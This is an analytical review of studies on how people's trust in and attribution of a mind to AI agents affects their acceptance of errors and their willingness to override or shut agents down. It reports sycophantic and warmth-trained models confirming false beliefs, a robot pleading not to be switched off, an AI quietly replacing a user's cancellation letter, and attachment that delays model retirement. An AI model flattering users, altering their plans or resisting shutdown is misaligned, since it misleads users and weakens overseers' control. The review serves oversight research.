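The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many participants would have made the same mistake without the assistant. Participants with a faulty assistant made 14.3 more errors per 100 puzzles than those without an assistant, and they consulted it on 52.8 of every 100 puzzles. If the assistant had no effect on puzzles where they didn't consult it, every 100 consultations caused about 27 extra errors. By the same reasoning, every 100 consultations of an accurate assistant prevented about 46 errors.

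Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They treat AI as a third system of thought alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they consider it as influential as the other two in today's decisions.

The experiments do not show that participants saw a mind in the assistant. Everyone who had an assistant had the same kind, so the experiments could not test whether a more humanlike one would have misled more people. The researchers measured participants' trust in AI, enjoyment of hard thinking, desire for definite answers and fluid intelligence, but none of these measures how much of a mind people attribute to AI. Convenience could explain the results equally well, since the assistant supplied a finished answer to a tiresome puzzle. Fluency could too, because a tidy explanation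 makes a wrong answer look as if somebody has worked it out.

The third experiment offers some support for the convenience explanation. Shaw and Nave paid participants in one group 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a lottery and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

| When participants consulted the assistant | Ordinary conditions | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
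| Followed its right answers | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected its wrong answers | 20.0% | 42.3% |

Both rates improved, so these people became better at telling right advice from wrong, rather than just more suspicious. They were probably solving more of the puzzles themselves, since the payment and feedback also raised accuracy on a puzzle without the assistant from 42% to 64%. The improvement is what we would expect if people follow bad advice to save effort, because paying them gave them a reason to make the effort. But the feedback also showed them how often the assistant was wrong, which could have reduced their trust in any adviser, human or machine. Even with payment and feedback, they followed more than half of the wrong answers.

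In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle did not make people follow more wrong advice. This result is less informative about convenience, because consulting the assistant also takes time.

In the first experiment, participants who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. This supports the part of premise 5 about trust, but that trust could have come from AI's good record on other tasks, from liking technology or from attributing a mind to it. To separate these causes, researchers could show one group wrong answers and explanations in a conversation, and show another group the same content as plain entries on a help page. If both groups accepted the wrong answers equally often, mind attribution would not be needed to explain the errors.

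### Warmer agents may make more mistakes

Users of a warm chat agent could end up with more errors even if they are as vigilant as anyone else, because the agent itself may be less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five language models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then compared the warm versions with the originals on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

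Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and about 12 when the user expressed sadness. (The paper's abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points.) Two of the models were also trained to sound cold, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the extra mistakes seem to come from warmth and not from retraining itself. Instructing a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

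Suppose users accept 60% of the wrong answers they see, whatever the agent's manner. If a plain agent gives 20 wrong answers in 100 and a warm one gives 27, users will accept 12 errors from the plain agent and about 16 from the warm one, even though they catch the same share of errors from both. Someone who compared only the totals might wrongly conclude that warmth made users less careful. Yazan and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both chatbots the same facts.

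The extra errors may also be unusually hard to catch. When a warm model confirms a user's false belief, the answer gives them no reason to check it. But the models in the study date from 2024, and developers have since had time to correct the problem, so the effect may be larger or smaller in agents from late 2026.

### Flattery without a human manner

An agent that tells users what they want to hear can distort their judgment even if it sounds like a machine. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, then tested how such endorsement affects users.

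In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a personal conflict taken from an online forum, where readers had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. The researchers separately varied whether the response sounded like a machine or a close friend. People whose response took their side considered themselves more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or make amends. The friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgments, but it modestly affected how moral the AI seemed and whether people would use it again.

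In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Flattery again made people surer that they were right, this time by about 1 point. Those who got the flattering chatbot also trusted it more, and they called it objective or fair about as often as other participants called the critical one objective or fair.

These differences overstate the effect of flattery alone, because neither experiment had a neutral version. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed the non-flattering chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so part of the gap comes from criticism that made people less sure of themselves. The experiments also varied the chatbot's style but not whether people saw a mind in it, and a chatbot that takes the user's side might seem to understand her in any style. Still, if a humanlike manner were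 the main reason users accept a bad judgment, the friendly tone should have made the flattery more persuasive, and Cheng and colleagues found no sign of that.

### After a visible mistake

Seeing a mind in an agent might also make users slow to lower their trust after they catch a mistake, as in the 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people were more forgiving of errors by a highly anthropomorphic chatbot.

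Chat agents now routinely apologize when a user points out an error, and a good apology could restore trust whether or not the agent deserves it. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake and a user objected. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that expressed sympathy and one that explained what had gone wrong. They generally preferred the explanation, but they favored sympathy when the chatbot had suggested careers to the user based on a stereotype about women, and had no clear preference when it had invented a reference.

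Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked, not whether they trusted or relied on the chatbot afterwards. Alice had already noticed every mistake, so the study does not concern missed errors. They cite an experiment by Kim and Song in which humanlike agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, and machine-like agents when they blamed circumstances. A humanlike manner therefore does not make every apology more effective.

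Unlike sympathy, an explanation can also help users calibrate their trust. If an agent says that it mixed up two time zones, the user knows to check the other times in her itinerary. But this helps only if the explanation is reliable, and a fluent agent can give a plausible but wrong account of its mistake.

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured what people do after seeing errors. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

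| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate participants had seen. Their bids fell by 6 cents where this value fell by 20, so their reliance followed the tool's record only weakly. They also bid too little throughout, perhaps because they disliked gambling or doubted that they could write good instructions for the tool. It made no significant difference whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams. Anthis and colleagues did not vary how humanlike the tool seemed, so their study cannot show whether users would have kept more confidence in a chatty one. But the tool drew diagrams and did not hold conversations, which suggests that reliance can respond weakly to errors even when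 a tool does not seem very humanlike.

All these participants could see the failures, because the researchers pointed them out or a diagram was visibly wrong. Chen's participants had no such help with Theta's answers. Even so, viewers of the companion video who had already worked through the eight questions rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41 out of 7, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet done so. Theta's contradictions may have lowered their opinion of the models, much as Weizenbaum expected odd replies to do, but errors in coherent text would not give users this reason to reconsider.

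## Does it make people less willing to override an AI?

An overseer who notices a mistake still has to act on it, and according to Premise 6, people will be more reluctant to overrule an agent if they see a mind in it. As of December 2026, no experiment appears to have tested this on a modern AI agent by changing how much of a mind people see in it. The nearest evidence is mixed. Some people left a robot switched on because it begged them to, and thousands of users protested when OpenAI retired a model. But when a chatbot expressed emotions about its mistakes, people became slightly more willing to correct it. Doctors quite often give up a correct diagnosis for an AI's wrong one, but the trials don't show that they do so because they see a mind in the AI.

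### Three acts and four reasons to hesitate

Overriding an AI can mean rejecting its recommendation, as when a doctor keeps her own diagnosis; stopping it during a task, as when an engineer halts an agent before it deletes a folder; or retiring it, as when a company withdraws a model for good. Rejecting a recommendation can take a second. Stopping a task requires somebody to be watching at the right moment and may leave the work half done. Retirement is the most final, and ordinary users of a commercial model have no say in it unless they protest.

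Attributing a mind to the agent could make people hesitate to override it for four reasons. They may defer to it because it seems to know better. They may find it awkward to contradict, especially if it argues back. They may feel sorry for it. Or they may feel that the agent can answer for its own mistakes, which gives them less reason to prevent those mistakes.

A simple calculation shows how each of these could stop someone from acting. Let p be the overseer's estimate of the chance that the agent is making a mistake, and L the harm if the mistake goes ahead. Let w be the share of that harm she feels responsible for, D the cost of stopping an agent that was right, and S the discomfort of stopping it at all. She will stop the agent when

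p × w × L > (1 − p) × D + S,

which rearranges to

p > (D + S) / (w × L + D).

Suppose L is 100, D is 10, and she thinks there is a 20% chance of a mistake.

| What the overseer feels | Her estimate of p | She stops the agent if p is above | Does she stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full responsibility and no discomfort | 20% | 9% | Yes |
| Deference, which lowers p to 5% | 5% | 9% | No |
| Awkwardness or sympathy, which raises S to 15 | 20% | 23% | No |
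| Responsibility for only 30% of the harm | 20% | 25% | No |

This calculation suggests that discomfort should matter less as the stakes rise, although people don't work it out while watching an agent. If the mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, the same discomfort raises the threshold only from 0.1% to 0.25%. An experiment in which nothing depends on the decision may therefore exaggerate how much pity or politeness would affect a real overseer.

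People who think an AI is intelligent would plausibly defer to it, since people defer to those they expect to be right. People who think it has experience, meaning that it can feel, would sympathize with it, since sympathy only makes sense for something that feels. Gray and colleagues' respondents likewise tied punishment to intelligence and harm to experience. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) similarly links an AI's capacity to plan and decide with moral responsibility, and its capacity to feel with moral consideration. It is still only a hypothesis that the two kinds of attribution affect overriding differently, because these are moral judgments rather than decisions to override an AI.

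Misplaced trust is also a cause in premise 6, but only deference clearly depends on trust. Someone can feel sorry for an agent she does not trust, so sympathy could make people reluctant to switch an agent off even if premise 4, about trust, were false.

### Doctors who follow the machine

There is more evidence about rejecting recommendations than about other kinds of override. People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took more of its advice about populations, which is consistent with deference. Giving AI advisers a human manner has had less effect. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made decisions with advice from a panel of three AI systems. Adding photographs, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change how accurate their decisions were. But only about 30 people did each task with the humanlike panel, and the researchers compared them with participants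 from an earlier study.

*What's the Difference?* (2026) reports an experiment on self-diagnosis in which 81 people heard an AI's recommendations in both a humanlike and a machine-like voice. They changed their diagnosis far more often when the AI contradicted it than when the AI confirmed it. A contradiction multiplied the odds of a change by about 440 with the humanlike voice (95% confidence interval 53 to 3,640) and about 120 with the machine-like one (31 to 467). These intervals overlap so much that the difference between the voices could easily be chance.

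Professionals don't always use their own knowledge to judge an AI's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI assistant that cites medical sources. CORA raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who were right kept their answer in 31 of the 48 cases (65%) where CORA was wrong, and physicians who were wrong switched in 110 of the 171 cases (64%) where CORA was right.

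The citations seemed to matter a lot. Physicians who were right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and a physician who already found the wrong answer persuasive may have been more likely to think the sources supported it. Still, the pattern suggests that the physicians were weighing what looked like evidence rather than giving in to a personality.

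A trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the comparison group, after adjustment. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the drop in the affected cases was about 28 points. Some of the gap reflects help that the first group did not get, because the comparison group received good advice. The trial therefore can't show how much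 worse the physicians did with bad advice than they would have done alone.

The size of such effects also depends on how researchers count. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave up a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so it isn't comparable to the 35% of cases in which Chanda's physicians abandoned a right answer. As a share of all 736 decisions, Chanda's physicians turned a right answer into a wrong one in 23, or about 3%.

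None of these trials separates mind attribution from ordinary automation bias, because none varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that automation bias can be severe without a conversation. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms, each with a suggested category that they said came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product look reliable, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category, as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning.

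| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A category label printed beside an image has few of the cues that make a chat agent seem like a person. The review calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias worse, but reports no study that tested this directly.

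Doctors can also make too little use of AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. The doctors either disregarded some good advice or did not prompt GPT-4 in a way that produced it, so reluctance to override the AI cannot explain the result.

People seem more willing to override an AI when they have something at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in a series of experiments that paying people for accuracy made them more likely to override AI advice. This fits the calculation above, in which higher stakes lower the threshold for acting.

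### Stopping an agent halfway

There is much less evidence about people who stop an agent during a task, and most of it concerns attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which drew on interviews and observations, found that lapses in oversight often happen without the user noticing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Neither problem requires the user to see a mind in the agent, since a person might approve the hundredth request from an accounting program just as carelessly.

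*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) comes closer to a conflict between a person and an AI. Participants had a cancellation letter to send, and the AI helped, resisted or quietly changed the plan. When it helped, 88.3% sent a letter that cancelled. When it replaced the cancellation with a suspension request, 45 of the 60 participants sent the AI's version, seven sent a cancellation and eight sent nothing. When it resisted, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they sent matched their decision.

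Resistance therefore seems to have kept some people from carrying out their decision. They might have found it awkward to insist, but they might also have been persuaded or given up because it was taking too long. The replaced letter is even harder to interpret, because the researchers asked about people's intentions only after the letters had gone, and anyone who never noticed the change had nothing to override.

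### A robot that asked to stay on

The best-known experiment on switching off a machine used a small humanoid robot called Nao. In *Do a robot’s social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the robot, planning a week's schedule and answering its questions. With some participants the robot joked and talked about itself, while with others it kept to the task. A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half of the sessions the robot said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

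Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Some of those who left it on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next, were afraid of doing something wrong, or pointed out that they had been given a choice.

The robot's personality, however, did not significantly affect the decision. Among people who switched it off after the plea, those who had met the friendly robot hesitated for about 6 seconds and those who had met the machine-like one for about 14. Horstmann and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that the emotional outburst clashed with the machine-like robot's earlier behavior, so people needed time to make sense of it. As expected, people liked the friendly robot better and consequently felt more stress after the decision. A humanlike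 manner may therefore make overriding a robot less pleasant without making people less likely to do it.

Nobody in the experiment had a reason to switch the robot off, so even slight pity would be enough to make someone leave it on. Still, 30 of the 43 people ignored the plea. Horstmann and colleagues also describe earlier experiments in which people had firm instructions. In one, every participant gave a robot what they believed was the strongest electric shock, and in another, every participant followed an order to smash a small robot with a hammer. An overseer whose job is to stop a faulty agent is in a position more like that of the participants in these earlier experiments.

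Nao was also hard to switch off, and 35 of the 71 people who tried needed more than one attempt. A stop button that is hard to use could easily prevent more overrides than sympathy does.

### Feeling sorry for a chatbot that fails

Sympathy might also make people want to help an agent do better. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 244 people who labeled 20 images together with a chatbot. The chatbot was right about the first 12 images and wrong about the last eight. It then apologized and blamed its working conditions, citing dust, poor cooling and long hours. The researchers varied whether it had a human name and picture, whether it expressed emotions such as sadness and self-blame, and whether it used emojis.

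| | Few emotions | Many emotions |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a mind it seemed to have (1 to 7) | 2.70 | 4.14 |
| Participants' sympathy and similar feelings (1 to 7) | 3.26 | 4.77 |
| Willingness to help it when it is in trouble (1 to 5) | 3.76 | 4.11 |

People were asked about their willingness to help, with "correcting a wrong label" as the example, so the emotional chatbot made them somewhat more willing to do what an overseer should do. Under Premise 6, we would expect the opposite if sympathy always discouraged correction. The human name and the emojis had no significant effect on this willingness, although they, like the emotional language, made people's messages more comforting.

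Li and colleagues asked participants a single question about their willingness to correct the chatbot, and did not observe whether they later did so. Helping an agent fix a label also differs from taking the task away from it. A sympathetic manager may spend hours correcting a struggling employee's work and, for the same reason, put off replacing him. Sympathy may likewise make people more willing to correct a chat agent but slower to switch it off, though Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to switch one off.

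### When a company retires a model

The clearest real case of people opposing a shutdown is GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it within days after users protested. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts from the first protest. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping the model, and each could count towards two categories.

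| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| The style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social and ethical values | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |

Neither study measured whether the protesters thought GPT-4o had a mind. People can grieve for a closed café without thinking it had feelings, and many posts complained about losing a choice or a working method. The posts also came from very few of ChatGPT's users. Wu's study drew on 6,270 accounts, which averaged about ten posts each, and Lai's drew on 381.

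The protest still helped bring GPT-4o back for six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement may lead its users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment a safety concern. A similar protest could delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model. But OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o as part of a product change, and users might be more understanding if they heard that a model was dangerous. OpenAI also eventually retired GPT-4o despite the protest.

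People can protest the loss of GPT-4o and still, as Tom Roberts observes, wipe or switch off chatbots with few qualms. Someone who deletes a conversation chose to do so and can start another a minute later, whereas GPT-4o's users lost the model itself because somebody else decided to remove it. Lai found that talk of lost choice was associated with protests about users' rights, which suggests that people may mind an imposed shutdown much more than one they carry out themselves. Overseers control the shutdown, so the protests may be a poor guide to how they behave.

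### Who takes the blame

If people see an AI as responsible for what it does, an overseer may feel less need to intervene. People do blame AI systems. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 participants read about a bad outcome involving an AI system and its user. They gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45.

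However, results vary with the situation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes one experiment in which people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when the two shared a car and both made mistakes, and another in which people blamed automated drivers more. It also describes a study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm that machines caused, but expected developers to pay more.

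A human overseer may even attract extra blame. Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failures, however little control they had. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) examines cases in which people hold a human more responsible for a team's wrongdoing because the teammate is an AI. It argues that this happens because an AI's place in a team limits its autonomy, however capable its mind may seem. An overseer who expected such blame would have more reason to override the agent.

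There is some evidence that seeing more of a mind in an AI shifts blame towards it, including the small experiment in which participants then blamed the company less. But all these studies asked people to judge an event that was already over. None showed that overseers let more mistakes through when they expect the AI to take the blame. For now, the idea that shifting blame makes people less willing to override an AI is a plausible inference about their motives.

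### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes listed in the law, such as screening job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. A general chat agent does not count as high-risk merely because it converses.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar means. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must separately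 confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The article names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but it does not mention sympathy, awkwardness or the attribution of a mind. Awareness alone may do little, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors soon after taking a course on evaluating AI critically. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

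These requirements do not apply yet. Under an amendment published on EUR-Lex in 2026, they take effect on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

### The experiment that is missing

A direct test of premise 6 would have people supervise an agent on a task such as reorganizing a company's files, where it sometimes starts to do something harmful. Every version of the agent would take the same steps, and all participants would know how often it makes mistakes. The researchers would separately vary the intelligence and the experience that participants attribute to the agent. Some participants would first see it explain difficult ideas, which should raise the intelligence they attribute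 to it. Some would work with a version that describes feelings about its work, which should raise the experience they attribute to it. Another group would see the same steps as a plain log, without any conversation, to measure ordinary automation bias.

The software would flag each harmful step, and participants would say whether it was a mistake before deciding what to do. If they recognized a mistake and still let it pass, that would show reluctance rather than inattention. They would earn money for preventing harm and lose some for needless interruptions, with low stakes in half the sessions and high stakes in the rest. At the end they would have to shut the agent down and erase its memory, and in some sessions it would object.

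To test whether people who attribute a mind to an AI are less willing to override it, researchers could use measures from *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). These include how often users intervene, how much of the work they take over, and how often they hand control back to the agent. Researchers would also have to count how often users interrupt harmless steps.

If the hypothesis about the two kinds of attribution is right, people will let more harmful steps through when the agent seems more intelligent, and when it seems to have feelings, they will mainly delay the final shutdown. The delay should shrink when the stakes are high. The researchers would need about 290 people at each level of attributed intelligence to detect a fall from 80% to 70% in the share who stop a harmful step. If people let the same harmful steps through in every version, including the plain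 log, attributing a mind to the agent would not explain why they didn't intervene.

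## What restores calibrated oversight

Any proposal to improve oversight rests on an assumption about why people go wrong. A label saying "this is an AI" helps only if users have forgotten that or never knew. Asking users to answer before they see the agent's answer makes sense if they would otherwise accept it to save effort. Testing these measures therefore also tests the explanations behind them. Reminding people that they are talking to a machine has changed almost nothing. Some measures that make people think harder have led them to accept fewer wrong answers, but often fewer right ones too.

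### Labels and warnings

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a permanent banner during it, both marking the chatbot's text as AI-generated. A third saw the same card and banner, plus the chatbot's instructions to argue for the policy and hide that it was trying to persuade.

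| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The researchers could rule out an effect of the plain label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. People noticed the label, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But they already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of each group said so, and 29.5% of the group without a label remembered seeing one.

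The instructions told people something new and halved the chatbot's influence. That doesn't necessarily mean people judged better, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured how far opinions moved, not whether they moved for good reasons. The chatbot argued with facts and evidence, so people may have discounted its sound arguments along with the weak ones.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery on 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one saying that the chatbot was AI, not human. A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that such agreement harms relationships and well-being.

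The plain banner had no detectable effect. The two warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but did not significantly change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends. The strongest warning lowered trust in the chatbot's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were in the right by a similar amount, 0.09, though only the first result was statistically significant. The data therefore do not establish Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that warnings change how people see the AI without reducing its influence. Any effect on people's judgment is probably small, but it may not be zero.

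General warnings about mistakes have done little better. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested that warning on medical students who were using ChatGPT to make diagnoses. The warning did not change how the students responded to its advice, according to a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*.

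### Removing the human touches

Macrine suggests changing how the agent presents itself, which a label does not do. She would replace "I think" with "The model outputs" and "I understand" with "The pattern matches". She would also replace the agent's name with a model identifier and its apologies with neutral corrections.

People have proposed more ways to make AI seem less humanlike than they have tested. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), an inventory of such changes for AI text, includes a 2023 proposal to replace "I" with "language models". Its proposers didn't measure how the change would affect people's view of the system or whether it would prevent any harm. Cohn and colleagues did test pronouns in their experiment on synthetic voices. The voice made the information seem more accurate, but the effect of "I" on trust depended on the context.

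In the experiments on humanlike design, the plain versions of the chatbot Alex and the financial adviser David seemed less human, but people trusted them about as much as the humanlike versions. If Macrine's changes have the same effect, they will make agents seem less like people without making users much more careful.

Some humanlike traits may even help. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and a chatbot that mixed false answers with correct ones. People were less susceptible to the false answers when the chatbot was polite than when it was neutral. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, people agreed with more wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Both results could be right, since politeness is different from enthusiasm, but a designer who removed every humanlike trait might remove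 a useful one.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Users may accept wrong answers because the agent states them as confidently as right ones. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. The first-person wording, the kind Macrine would remove, had the larger effect, although the difference between the two may be due to chance.

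Other results are less encouraging. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which hedging made people accept fewer answers without making them more accurate. This could happen if the agent hedges wrong answers no more often than right ones. Suppose an agent gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and users accept 90% of plain answers but only 50% of hedged ones. If the agent hedges every answer, users accept 50 answers instead of 90, but 80% of the answers they accept are right in both cases.

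| Where the agent hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 72 | 18 |
| On the 20 wrong answers | 72 | 10 |
| On 20 answers chosen at random | about 66 | about 16 |

When a model hedges at random, users lose about six right answers and avoid about two wrong ones. Real models have sometimes done worse than random. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites evidence that English-language models were less accurate when they expressed certainty. One likely cause is that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones. Blanchard and colleagues report that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when researchers matched a model's wording to its actual confidence.

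Even a well-placed hedge helps only if the user can answer the question better than the agent, or can find somebody who can. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, people who saw an AI's confidence scores accepted more of its high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

### Answering first

If people follow bad advice to save effort, making them think before they see it should help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this "cognitive forcing". In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared several versions of it in a nutrition experiment with 199 people. In one version, people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. Taken together, the versions reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the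 worst ratings to the versions that helped most.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 Americans answer hard logic questions from a law school admission test, then see a language model's advice and answer again. Participants received a bonus for correct answers. The advice was as likely to be wrong as right. One group saw plain advice. A second also saw a request to verify it, and a third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red or pink. A fourth saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table counts only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

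| Form of the advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a request to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Every participant answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot show how much answering first helped. But participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice when it was given in plain form.

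Highlighting made people follow wrong advice 18 points less and right advice 14 points less. The second drop was not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that people became warier in general rather than better at spotting errors. The request to verify, one sentence at the end of a long answer, did best and was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04). However, Bo and colleagues tested that ratio 12 times in their experiment, so one such result could easily be chance. The request also did not improve the ratio when the same people estimated the number of beans in a jar, and the similar warning to medical students had no effect.

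In the jar task, the advice with an implied answer left out the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves. The share who moved at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when it was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. In both cases, many people apparently decided the calculation was not worth the trouble.

These changes affected how much work the advice required and how certain it looked, but hardly affected how human the adviser seemed. Effort and fluency therefore explain the results at least as well as seeing a mind does. None of the researchers measured whether people attributed less of a mind to the adviser afterwards.

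### An agent that only asks questions

An agent that never gives answers cannot lead anyone to accept a wrong one. In *Trust by Design*, Hassan, Aboromi and Unkelos-Shpigel (2026) built CASELy on roughly this principle, to help students reflect on difficult situations at university. During conversations, it asks one question at a time, bases each question on what the student has written, and gives no advice or interpretation. The system does make some judgments before the conversation, when it scores the student's social and emotional skills and suggests exercises.

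The pilot study had four participants. Three students talked to the agent and gave the experience an average rating of 1.50 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the fourth used the system without the conversation and rated it 0. Hassan and colleagues say the results show how limiting an agent can calibrate trust, but a comparison with one person cannot show this. They also did not measure reliance or whether anyone caught an error.

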